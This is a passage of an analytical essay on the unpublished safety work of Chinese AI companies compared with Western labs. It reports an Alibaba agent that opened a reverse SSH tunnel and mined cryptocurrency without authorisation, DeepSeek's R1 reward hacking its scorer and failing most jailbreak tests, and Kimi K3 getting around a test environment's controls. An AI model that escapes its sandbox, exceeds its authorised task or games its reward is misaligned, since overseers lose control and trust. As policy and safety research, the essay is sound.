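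Companies probably do less safety work when they get less credit for it. If customers, investors and officials give a company little credit for a biological test, it has little reason to run one or publish the results. The risk of bad publicity may also keep some alarming results private.

### Western companies keep work private too

Western companies also withhold safety research, which gives some support to the view that Chinese companies may have unpublished work of their own. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety and that most of their work wasn't published. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes him along with other current and former staff, whose experiences differed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on existential risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met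 resistance on several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution.

Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that the company generally lets staff publish, but that teams weigh the benefit against the effort. One said Anthropic had a policy of publishing safety research even when doing so hurt the company commercially, but added that it didn't publish everything.

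Google DeepMind has reportedly tightened its publication rules for commercial reasons. According to the essay's summary of a Financial Times article from April 2025, the company introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said it had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. People attribute the same fear of unflattering comparisons to Chinese companies.

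The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people in the self-driving car industry explained why companies rarely share crash data. They saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than a public good. Regulators won't allow an unsafe car on the road, so a company that solves a safety problem first can start selling first. A chatbot company in China has to pass a content test before launch but not a frontier risk evaluation, so knowledge about pathogens doesn't help it launch sooner.

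Wider measures also show that Western openness is limited. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing resources and effects on society. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Fudan University's summary. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters their leading models have or how much data they used.

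The fall in the average is weak evidence about safety work. The index covers much else, and an average can fall because researchers add secretive companies or ask harder questions. Fudan University also reports that nearly all leading developers publish capability scores, while most omit many scores on responsible AI benchmarks, which measure things like bias and compliance with harmful requests. Only Claude Opus 4.5 came with more than two such scores. So companies everywhere tend to publish the numbers that flatter them. But system cards also include tests outside those benchmarks, so a company can omit the benchmarks and still publish a long chapter on biological risk.

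American and Chinese companies keep different things private. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models but publishes its tests for dangerous abilities. Z.ai told investors that GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters but hasn't published any such test for it. Each company publishes what helps its business. Anthropic sells access to a model that nobody else can run, so it needs to protect the design and reassure buyers. Z.ai releases free weights to attract developers, who need to know the model's size to run it.

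Mistral shows that a company can be quiet about frontier safety without any of the reasons particular to China. It is based in Paris, doesn't file with the CAC and has no censorship-related training to conceal. Yet it has published no safety framework and ranked below all three Chinese companies in the July 2026 index. Like them, it is best known for open-weight models and competes with richer American companies. One company can't prove much, but Mistral's record suggests that part of the Chinese companies' silence comes from being challengers with limited resources and open models.

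### Which commercial reasons are specific to China?

Most of the drawbacks of publishing safety work are not specific to China. OpenAI's researchers are also short of time, and Google DeepMind also worries about giving rivals something to quote. Reassuring people about open weights is difficult for any company that releases them, including Mistral. Price wars put particular pressure on Chinese start-ups, but not on Alibaba or Tencent.

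The stronger differences are in what a company can gain by making safety work public. A Chinese company can influence standards from inside a committee, its domestic customers ask mainly about privacy, price and acceptable content, and Chinese investors may be less impressed by a warning than American investors are. The evidence about investors is thin because it rests mostly on Sun's comparison of fundraising in the two countries. It is also unclear whether Chinese researchers choose an employer for its safety record, as some American researchers do.

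These weaker rewards make some unpublished testing plausible, but they can't easily explain a gap as large as the one in the public record. Suppose an American company does 100 pieces of frontier safety work and publishes 30, while a Chinese company publishes three (these numbers are invented). If the Chinese company withholds the same share, it has done only ten pieces. To have done 100, it would have to withhold 97 percent of its work, compared with the American company's 70 percent. Weak rewards might well lead it to withhold a larger share, but they would also give it less reason to do that much work.

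## What have Chinese companies published in spite of these reasons?

Fear of exposing censorship doesn't always keep Chinese companies silent, since DeepSeek published the instructions for its content filter in September 2025. Fear of trouble doesn't either, because DeepSeek reported at the same time that simple tricks could make its most famous model give harmful answers most of the time. Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot have since published disclosures about agents and cyber attacks.

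### From preprint to *Nature*

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a preprint, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The abstract covers the model's reasoning, its training and the release of the weights, but doesn't mention safety. On 17 September, *Nature* published a revised version, the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement that includes about eleven pages on safety. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that this kind of outside review is rare for any AI company.

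Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to reviewers' comments by adding detail about its training data and R1's safety, and by toning down language that made the model sound human. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, argued that outsiders will struggle to judge a system's risks unless companies publicly share much of this process.

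DeepSeek also responded to the referees about the suspicion that it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It said that R1 had not learned by copying those models' reasoning examples, but acknowledged in the supplement that some web pages in its training data contained many answers the models had generated. DeepSeek published this even though its accusers could quote it, which suggests that avoiding such quotes was not its main concern.

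The review didn't lead DeepSeek to disclose everything. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the supplement's statement that the base model was trained on plain web pages and e-books, but gives DeepSeek a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

The supplement suggests that the reviewers got DeepSeek both to release old safety work and to do some more. For four of the six public benchmarks, DeepSeek took the scores, including R1's own, from an independent evaluation platform in April 2025, three months after the model's release, so it couldn't have had that comparison in January. But DeepSeek had trained R1 with 12,000 questions about harmlessness and a separate model that scored the answers, so some of the safety work it described was older than the release.

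### What DeepSeek tested

DeepSeek mostly tested how R1 responds to harmful requests. It used six public benchmarks covering subjects such as self-harm, fraud, social bias and privacy. With DeepSeek's external filter switched on, R1 averaged 95.0 percent on them, slightly above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6) and OpenAI's o1 (93.6). Without the filter, it averaged 85.9 percent.

Most of the drop came from HarmBench, where R1 scored 89.3 percent with the filter and 35.0 percent without it. DeepSeek blamed questions about copyright, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". But when it scored only R1's final answers and not the visible reasoning, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0 percent, so some of the harmful material must have been in the reasoning.

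DeepSeek also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, made up of 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and their English translations. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges on more than 95 percent of a sample. In a second round, DeepSeek added jailbreaks (instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training) to the same questions, drawing at random from 2,232 templates.

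| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with a jailbreak | Refusals with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
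| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the version without the filter. That version gave unsafe answers to 85.9 percent of the jailbreak questions, more than three times Claude's rate. The filter reduced the figure to 4.3 percent, mainly by refusing nearly everything. DeepSeek advised other developers to run a similar filter but cannot make them do so.

DeepSeek published damaging safety results for R1 without drawing attention to them. Its commentary used Claude as the example of the danger of jailbreaks, which lowered Claude's share of safe answers by 33.8 percentage points. By the same calculation, R1's share fell by 57.0 points. DeepSeek also praised R1's handling of questions about illegal behaviour, although 28.9 percent of R1's unfiltered answers to those questions were unsafe, compared with 14.1 percent of Claude's.

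Another test, in 50 languages, gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, so a model that refused every question would have scored 80 percent. R1 scored 85.9 percent with the filter, close to Claude's 88.3 percent. Without the filter it scored 74.2 percent, less than it would have scored by refusing every question.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by an AI governance researcher, calls DeepSeek's safety evaluation very thorough but objects that it was entirely static, while malicious users keep looking for new ways to attack a model. The objection is a little harsh because DeepSeek did simulate attacks, but it used a fixed collection of templates, and a real attacker can read a refusal, rephrase the request and try again. Testers who did the same would probably have got more past the filter than the 4.3 percent suggests. The post also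 criticises DeepSeek for not discussing who is responsible when the model produces harmful content.

A bigger limitation for frontier safety is that DeepSeek tested only what R1 was willing to say, not whether it could break into a simulated network, deceive its developers or help a biologist make a pathogen. If DeepSeek had repeated all these tests for V4, the Future of Life Institute's sheet on that model's severe risks would still have been almost blank.

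### The filter and Chinese politics

The supplement explains how DeepSeek's filter works. After each exchange on the official service, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 with review instructions, and the service uses V3's review to decide whether to withdraw the exchange. Ablove and colleagues had seen completed answers disappear from Chinese chatbots, and this is one way that can happen.

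DeepSeek published its review instructions in full. The eleven rules, many with examples, cover subjects such as hate speech, weapons, hacking, privacy and medical advice. The rule that most obviously covers Chinese politics is a single sentence saying that answers should comply with local policies, laws and regulations. Two others come close to politics. One forbids content that creates "extreme social division" or denies existing regulations, and the other forbids teaching people how to get around network restrictions. The instructions also refer to "universal values", whereas the national standard refers to core socialist values.

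The supplement does not include the keyword list, which would probably reveal more than the rules do. V3 reviews only conversations that match a keyword, so the list determines which subjects get a second check. DeepSeek described the list only as a collection of terms common in "ethical and safety scenarios".

The test results are equally uninformative about politics. One of the 28 kinds of harm is "Threats to National Security", but DeepSeek reported its scores in four broad groups and put this kind with ten others, including gambling and crimes against animals. *R1dacted* separates requests that all major models refuse, such as those for hacking methods, from political questions that only Chinese models refuse, but DeepSeek's figures combine them. The 50 languages include Uyghur and Tibetan, but DeepSeek translated the same questions into each language, so the scores don't show how R1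 discusses Xinjiang or Tibet.

DeepSeek also printed sample training examples for mathematics, programming and poetry, but none for harmlessness. Like Alibaba with Qwen3Guard, it described the system but withheld the sensitive examples. If the companies feared exposing censorship, we would expect these gaps, but we would also expect DeepSeek to have published no safety report, and it did publish one.

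### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In *Let It Flow* (December 2025), Alibaba's researchers introduced ROME, an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools. Alibaba disclosed that the agent, unprompted, had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside computer reach back in. It had also diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that ROME's task authorised neither action.

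This kind of behaviour is a frontier safety issue, and Alibaba had reasons to keep it private. The paper promotes the software that Alibaba used to train ROME, including a component meant to keep agents in secure, isolated environments. Reporting that an agent tunnelled out makes that component look less secure. Cloud customers might also worry about what else was running on Alibaba's processors.

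Alibaba had a concrete incident to report, and a research paper was a fairly safe place to report it. But one incident isn't enough to establish how often Alibaba's agents behave this way, which would take a systematic test.

Other researchers have already studied the case, and their findings are available for free to Alibaba's competitors and everyone else who runs agents. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* uses the case to examine a scheme in which an agent's operator lists the computers the agent may contact. The scheme could have flagged ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it through a tool that records destinations, but would have missed a tunnel opened inside an ordinary shell command.

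### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai warned about GLM-5.3 in August 2026 for a different reason, a jump in the model's capabilities. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2 but more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws.

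The model card lists "Emergent Cyber Capability" among the model's improvements, directly after its gains in coding, which supports the view that the warning was also publicity. Axios reported that Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance. This suggests the company expected to release the weights whatever the tests found.

After the delay, anyone could download the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence. By contrast, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills. Admitting the risk therefore drew criticism from abroad, though from a competitor rather than a government.

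Benchmark scores and a delay don't show what the security partners found during those two weeks or how Z.ai decided the model was safe enough, which are the most useful things to know. Readers would also want to know whether the new controls still work after someone modifies the model.

### Kimi's cyber limits and DeepSeek's reward hacking

Much less is known about Moonshot's limits on cyber misuse of Kimi, which Concordia AI's newsletter mentioned in autumn 2026. It is unclear why Moonshot set them. Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British test environment in August, and Beijing proposed its ban on exporting malicious-code AI in October. Either event could have prompted the limits, or Moonshot may simply have wanted to prevent abuse.

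A company can announce such limits without admitting much. Moonshot's limits show what it wants Kimi to refuse, but we would need a capability test to know how much damage Kimi could do without them.

DeepSeek had less to fear from writing about reward hacking. In the *Nature* supplement, the DeepSeek-AI Team described a case from R1's training, in which another model scored R1's answers for helpfulness. R1's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell, because it had learned to get high scores from that model instead of giving better answers. The passage includes a graph but no remedy. According to the same newsletter, DeepSeek was publishing methods to counter reward hacking by autumn 2026.

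Reward hacking is a safety concern because a model that learns to exploit flaws in its training signal may pursue goals its developers never intended. But fixing it also makes a model more useful, so DeepSeek could publish this work as ordinary research on better training, without admitting that R1 was dangerous. The main drawback was that rivals could copy the methods.

### What the companies promised

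Some Chinese companies have also promised to be open. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The Seoul text lets companies withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share these details with trusted parties such as their home governments. So a company can share a dangerous test result only with its regulator and still honour the commitment, but it can't keep its whole framework private.

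Z.ai had not published a framework by the July 2026 index, well over a year after the deadline. Mistral, which also signed the Seoul commitments, hadn't either, so the failure is not unique to Chinese companies. But secrecy is hard to accept as an excuse, because a framework doesn't have to include test results.

The missing framework also makes the GLM-5.3 delay harder to interpret. A good framework might require holding back a model with unexpected abilities. But without a published threshold, nobody outside Z.ai can tell what triggered the delay or whether Z.ai will treat the next model the same way.

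The December 2024 pledge, organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, has more Chinese signatories and requires less of them. The signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, agreed to test their models for risks and to be more open about their safety measures, but they didn't have to publish a specific document by a set date. As evidence that they kept their word, DeepSeek could cite its *Nature* supplement and Alibaba could cite Qwen3Guard. The terms are so loose that it is difficult to say anyone has broken them, though by mid-2026 none of the three had published a safety framework, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory had.

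### What overcame the reasons for silence

The table below gives the likely cause of each disclosure and the reason the company might have kept it private instead. Both columns are judgements, and the causes are less certain than the reasons.

| Disclosure | Likely cause | Reason for silence |
|---|---|---|
| R1's safety report | Reviewers' requests and the prestige of *Nature* | Exposure of censorship, bad publicity |
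| ROME's unauthorised actions | An incident | Trouble with customers or officials |
| GLM-5.3's cyber warning | A jump in capability | Trouble at home or abroad, cost of delay |
| Kimi's cyber limits | Unclear | Attention to possible misuse |
| Work on reward hacking | Interest in better training | Help to competitors |
| Z.ai's safety framework (unpublished) | A promise made in Seoul | Little that applies to a framework |

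Peer review led to the most disclosure by a company, probably because it offered a reward as well as scrutiny. A paper in *Nature* brings a Chinese start-up worldwide prestige, and DeepSeek had to satisfy the referees to get it. A system card brings no comparable recognition. But the referees were judging a paper on reasoning, and they had no power over DeepSeek's next release.

DeepSeek also had less to lose by then. In February 2025, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found critical safety flaws in R1, and added results from its own tests in Chinese. When DeepSeek published its jailbreak figures seven months later, it confirmed a weakness that was already public. Disclosing an unknown danger in a model on launch day would have taken more courage, and only Z.ai has come close to doing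 that.

Companies were therefore most willing to risk trouble by publishing when the facts were already public, or when the danger also made the model look impressive. Confidentiality doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle, since DeepSeek described a working content filter that also has to satisfy the regulator. Censorship was a reason to withhold only the most sensitive details, such as the keyword list.

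Commitments had the least effect. The Seoul promise is the only case in which a Chinese company agreed to publish a specific safety document by a specific date, and the company has still not published it.

None of these causes is likely to lead a company to publish a biological test. The company would have no incident to explain unless a disaster happened, and a high score wouldn't help it sell the model. *Nature*'s referees might have asked for such a test, but R1's safety report doesn't contain one.

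## What evidence is there of safety work that was done and not published?

DeepSeek may have tested its models more widely than its *Nature* supplement suggests. In September 2025, the month the paper came out, the South China Morning Post reported that the company had evaluated its models for frontier risks and kept the results private. Z.ai has since told a foreign nonprofit about some unpublished work of its own. Both accounts are thin, but they are more direct evidence than inferences from a company's motives.

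### DeepSeek's reported evaluation

The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Chang and Hsiao, who summarised the story, write that details of the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable and that attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. The findings are also unknown. The story is consistent with anything from an afternoon spent on public question sets to a year of work with biologists and security experts.

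Even the subject of the evaluation is a little uncertain. Chang and Hsiao call it a frontier risk evaluation, but they also say it assessed risks to "public safety and social stability". Chinese officials often use "social stability" to mean the absence of political unrest, so part of the work could have been content security. The timing also makes it possible that the reporter's source was describing the tests in *Nature*, which DeepSeek ran on R1 for the journal's referees. This is speculation, and "frontier risk" would be an odd name for tests of fraud and social bias, but one anonymous report isn't enough to rule it out.

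The report is still believable. DeepSeek had the staff and computing power for such an evaluation, and in December 2024 it had pledged to test its models for risks. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, both recently discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and stressed safety evaluation, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Executives who say this in public have probably asked someone to run some evaluations, although such statements are easy to make.

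DeepSeek's documents for V4, released in 2026, mention no tests for severe risks. If DeepSeek did evaluate its models in 2025, then either it also tested V4 and withheld those results too, perhaps for the reason Sarah Sun gave, or it didn't repeat the evaluation.

Insiders could settle the question. Much of what outsiders know about unpublished work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from current and former staff. Employees of Chinese companies have less encouragement to speak. The Future of Life Institute found that, of the nine companies in its index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and some of its reviewers noted that no whistleblower cases had been reported at DeepSeek or Z.ai. The lack of further leaks about DeepSeek's evaluation is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't take place.

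### What Z.ai said about itself

Z.ai's answers to the institute's 2026 survey don't depend on anonymous sources. The institute emailed its questions in April and printed the replies in July. The table compares Z.ai's main answers with OpenAI's.

| Subject | Z.ai | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None published yet | Published, with implementation in progress |
| Technical safety teams | One "Safety Center" with "10+" technical staff | Several, covering dangerous capabilities, interpretability and scheming, among other subjects |
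| Independent outside tests before release | None commissioned | Tests by American and British government institutes and private groups |
| Written policy on reporting unacceptable risk | Must notify a regulator, with no public statement | None |
| Fine-tuning for dangerous tasks | In one area of risk | None for GPT-5.5 |
| Plan for keeping AGI under control | Internal and unpublished | Published |

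The institute had asked about teams that mainly do technical safety research, such as evaluating dangerous capabilities or studying a model's internal workings. It also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Z.ai described its Safety Center's mission as immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and a controller for its online service. It didn't list any longer-term research. "10+" could mean 11 people or 30, but either would be a small team for all of a company's products.

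Z.ai's answer about fine-tuning is the best evidence of hidden frontier safety work. In a fine-tuning test, developers train a copy of their model to be good at a dangerous task, then measure its ability. This helps them estimate what a malicious user could do after downloading the weights and training the model in the same way. OpenAI ran such tests for biological and cyber risks on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and published the findings. For GPT-5.5, whose weights it has not released, OpenAI instead tested a version without refusal training.

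Z.ai said in the survey that it had run such tests before releasing its current model, and it chose only "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy" as the area of risk. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Testing for this is frontier safety work, but the institute's sheet for GLM-5 lists scheming and misalignment as "Not Mentioned". If Z.ai's answer is accurate, the company ran a test for a severe risk and left it out of its published account.

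This is a strange area to choose, because the danger from retraining open weights is clearest in biology and cyber attacks. A malicious user would want a model that is better at those things, but few criminals would want one that deceives them. Z.ai may have had a good reason, or somebody may have ticked the closest box for a broader test of how its agents behave. The survey had no questions about how companies ran the test or what they found.

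Two other answers suggest further unpublished work. Z.ai said that it had released the same version of its model that went through the final round of safety evaluations, so there was a final round, though the institute's sheet records no details of it. Z.ai also claimed to have all five of the emergency measures that the survey listed:

- the ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
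- the ability to tighten safeguards or switch off particular functions quickly
- at least one live emergency drill in the past year
- a written plan with a named person in charge and staff on duty at all hours
- round-the-clock contacts in government for particular dangers, such as biological or cyber risks

The institute credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". These measures protect people who use Z.ai's own service. The company can replace the model behind its chatbot within 12 hours, but it can't recall a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

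Z.ai's policy of notifying a regulator is harder to interpret. As the survey words it, such a policy requires a company to notify the authorities when a model exceeds the level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework. Z.ai has not published such a framework. It may have internal thresholds, which would be another example of unpublished safety work. Or it may have answered with its ordinary duties to Chinese regulators in mind, in which case the answer reveals little about frontier safety.

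### An unpublished plan

The survey also asked whether each company had a plan to ensure that AGI would remain "controllable, safe and beneficial". Z.ai replied that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and there were "still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions".

This is a rare case of a Chinese company explaining why it kept safety work private. Z.ai's stated reason was that its plan wasn't ready. It didn't mention any of the four reasons outsiders usually give: censorship, confidential dealings with regulators, trouble at home or abroad, and competitors. If one of these had been the real reason, Z.ai might not have told a foreign nonprofit. But if its explanation is true, outsiders lost less than they would have if it had withheld a good plan.

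American companies also keep such plans internal. Anthropic chose the same answer, although it linked to one of its compliance documents. But Anthropic's other publications give readers some idea of what its plan might contain, while the institute's reviewers saw little strategy at Z.ai beyond deference to government guidance. One reviewer called this "complete passivity" for a company building highly advanced AI.

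Nobody outside Z.ai has checked these answers, and a company could give a false answer that flatters it with little risk of being caught. But Z.ai also admitted that it had no framework, no outside testers and no safety team working on longer-term research. A company trying to look as good as possible would have been vaguer about those gaps, so Z.ai's claim to have run a fine-tuning test deserves some trust.

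### Teams at Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so less is known about how they organise safety work. The institute described Alibaba as having a "two-layered safety strategy", with one layer in the Qwen team that builds the models and another in Alibaba's security team. Presumably the Qwen team handles training and classifiers such as Qwen3Guard, while the security team protects the services that run the models. Reviewers raised the safety framework grades of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai slightly because both have dedicated safety teams.

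Alibaba therefore has people who could run frontier risk evaluations. The institute's summary doesn't say how many there are, or that they have run any. A company whose safety staff worked only on content, hacking and customer data could just as well have the same two layers.

ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety looks even less like a hidden testing programme. It grew out of a global data team set up in 2023, according to TechNode. That team had supported TikTok, the Seed model group and Dola, the overseas version of Doubao. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Someone with that background would know a lot about moderating what people post, which is closer to content security than to biological or loss-of-control risks.

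The reported work includes "standards and quality evaluation" for ByteDance's models, and a team that evaluates models could add a test for dangerous capabilities. The team also ranks alongside Seed, which might give its staff more freedom to object to a release. But these are inferences from an organisation chart, and the report doesn't describe a frontier test.

### Do the models behave as if somebody had done the work?

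If Chinese companies had done a lot of hidden safety work, it might show in their models. A developer that had privately tested for biological risk and taken the results seriously would probably train its model to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders can test for these refusals without the company's help.

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison. It grades companies on "risk assessment", which depends on what they disclose, and "current harms", which depends heavily on how their models perform in outside safety tests. For current harms, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a C- and DeepSeek a D-, while Anthropic got a B- and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. On the index's scale, the three Chinese companies trail the three leaders by about 0.9 points in current harms and 2.3 points in risk assessment. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected.

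The models look better than the disclosures do, so Alibaba and Z.ai must have done safety work that the F for risk assessment doesn't capture. This is evidence of unpublished safety work in general, but weaker evidence of frontier safety work, because the benchmarks mostly test things such as fairness, honesty and refusal of harmful requests, and Chinese law already pushes companies to work on several of these. The current harms grade also covers lawsuits, privacy and military contracts, which lowered some American companies' grades and made the gap with Chinese companies look smaller.

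Concordia AI measures the severe risks more directly. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeatedly tests models from different companies to track changes over time. It gives each model a separate risk index for cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an account of its early results, describes GPT and Claude models as consistently low-risk in all four areas. These are also among the most capable models, so their low scores must partly reflect how they respond when someone asks for help with something dangerous, not just a lack of dangerous abilities.

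The results for Chinese models were less steady. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models showed early spikes in risk followed by declines, including in cyber attacks. The declines are consistent with private safety work, since a company might have noticed a problem and fixed it without saying so. But outsiders had also been publishing these models' failures, and a company could have responded to those reports instead of running its own tests, as Remler suspected with biology.

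Across all the models tested, the highest risk index on record rose over the previous year by 31 percent for cyber attacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures track the worst score any model had reached so far, which can never fall, so one high-risk model could push it up even if most models were getting safer.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This is roughly what we would expect if companies did little frontier safety work beyond content security. A company can teach its model to refuse questions about pathogens much as it teaches it to refuse other forbidden questions. That method can't stop an agent from deceiving its developers, because there is no forbidden request to refuse. Z.ai's one fine-tuning test was on loss of control.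 But Concordia's platform also tests models from outside China, so the pattern may hold across the whole industry.

In July 2026 Concordia launched a second version of the platform. Its August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models could cause such a rise even if safeguards stayed the same, and the new version may measure risk differently. Either way, the update provides no evidence that unpublished safety work is improving as fast as the models' capabilities.

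### American government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has tested DeepSeek's models. In 2025 NIST announced that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that their security shortcomings and censorship might put developers and consumers at risk. The announcement was openly political, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI had an interest in finding fault, but DeepSeek had already confirmed in its own supplement that R1 was easy to jailbreak.

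CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 focused on capabilities. DeepSeek had reported that V4 performed about as well as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI used some tests that aren't public and found that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old, according to NIST. CAISI also called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, including in cyber skills.

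A test of ability shows that V4 was worth testing for severe risks, though not how much safety work DeepSeek did. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI worked with METR, an American nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can act on their own. DeepSeek disclosed no such work for V4, a model of similar ability.

The evaluation is also a reason to treat a company's private results with caution. If DeepSeek's public tests made V4 look about six months more advanced than the government's did, its unpublished safety tests might be just as lenient, and might reassure its managers without finding much.

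METR's records provide some evidence about whether foreign testers have been working quietly with Chinese companies. A list accompanying METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* marks its tests of recent GPT and Claude models as partnerships, but marks its June 2025 test of DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement". A Chinese company could have hired another tester, though Z.ai says it commissioned no independent testing of this kind.

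### Why behaviour is an imperfect test

A company may measure a risk without reducing it. In one documented case, DeepSeek measured how poorly R1 resisted jailbreaks without the external filter. An outsider who tested only the downloaded model would have found it poorly protected and might have concluded that DeepSeek had never checked.

The same could be true of frontier risks. Suppose Alibaba found that a Qwen model could help with a dangerous virology procedure, decided that the help was minor, and released the model unchanged. The model would behave exactly as it would have if nobody had tested it. Bad behaviour is therefore better evidence that a company didn't act on a risk than that it didn't test for it.

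A model's good behaviour can also be misleading evidence of unpublished safety work. A model may refuse to discuss pathogens because its developers tested for biological risk, because content training made it cautious in general, or because it learned from the answers of an American model that refuses such questions. Only the first explanation involves unpublished work on frontier risks.

Open weights complicate the comparison further, because developers can't patch copies they have already released. FAR.AI, a research organisation, evaluated a DeepSeek V4 model in *Security Stress Test* and points out that a method of getting around the safeguards can keep working indefinitely once someone shares it.

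Test results also depend heavily on which version the testers use. If they run the downloaded weights, they miss every filter on the company's own service, including any that came out of private testing. Comparing bare Chinese weights with a complete American service would therefore understate Chinese safety work. It would still be a fair measure of the danger to the public, since anyone can use the bare weights.

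### How far this supports each form of the hypothesis

Some unpublished safety tests probably exist, since there are separate accounts of tests at DeepSeek and Z.ai. If each account had an even chance of being right, and the two were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 75 percent. The Z.ai account seems more likely than that to be right, because the company had little to gain from inventing a test in a single area and got an F for risk assessment anyway.

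The strong form would require several companies to have programmes on roughly the American scale, and what Z.ai reported is evidence against this. Z.ai could have described a large programme in the survey without publishing any results, but it described a small team for product safety, one area of fine-tuning tests and no outside testers. The security reviews before GLM-5.3's staged release suggest that it may have expanded this work since then, but those reviews concerned cyber attacks and Z.ai announced them itself.

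We can't generalise from Z.ai to the richer companies, which could pay for a much larger programme. However, the evidence about Alibaba is limited to two teams with no known frontier tests, and the evidence about ByteDance to a department that mostly handles data. DeepSeek's reported evaluation might have been extensive, but the anonymous account of it gives no scope, date or findings, so we can't tell. For these companies, the strong form remains possible mainly because so little is known about them.

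## How much can be inferred from a company's silence?

DeepSeek released its model V3.2 in December 2025 and described it as only slightly behind the best American models. Shakeel Hashim wrote in *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, that the model's system card did not mention safety evaluations. He judged that the company "does not appear to have conducted any predeployment safety testing".

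Hashim acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run the tests without sharing them, and that outsiders had no way to know. He still thought the silence raised doubts about how seriously China takes AI safety and strengthened the case for American controls on chip exports.

A missing chapter in a system card is weak evidence by itself that the company skipped testing. How much we can infer from it depends on how likely DeepSeek was to test V3.2, and how likely it was to publish the results if it did. The newspaper report of a private evaluation at DeepSeek, three months earlier, makes testing somewhat more plausible but also suggests that the company doesn't always publish.

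### From silence to a probability

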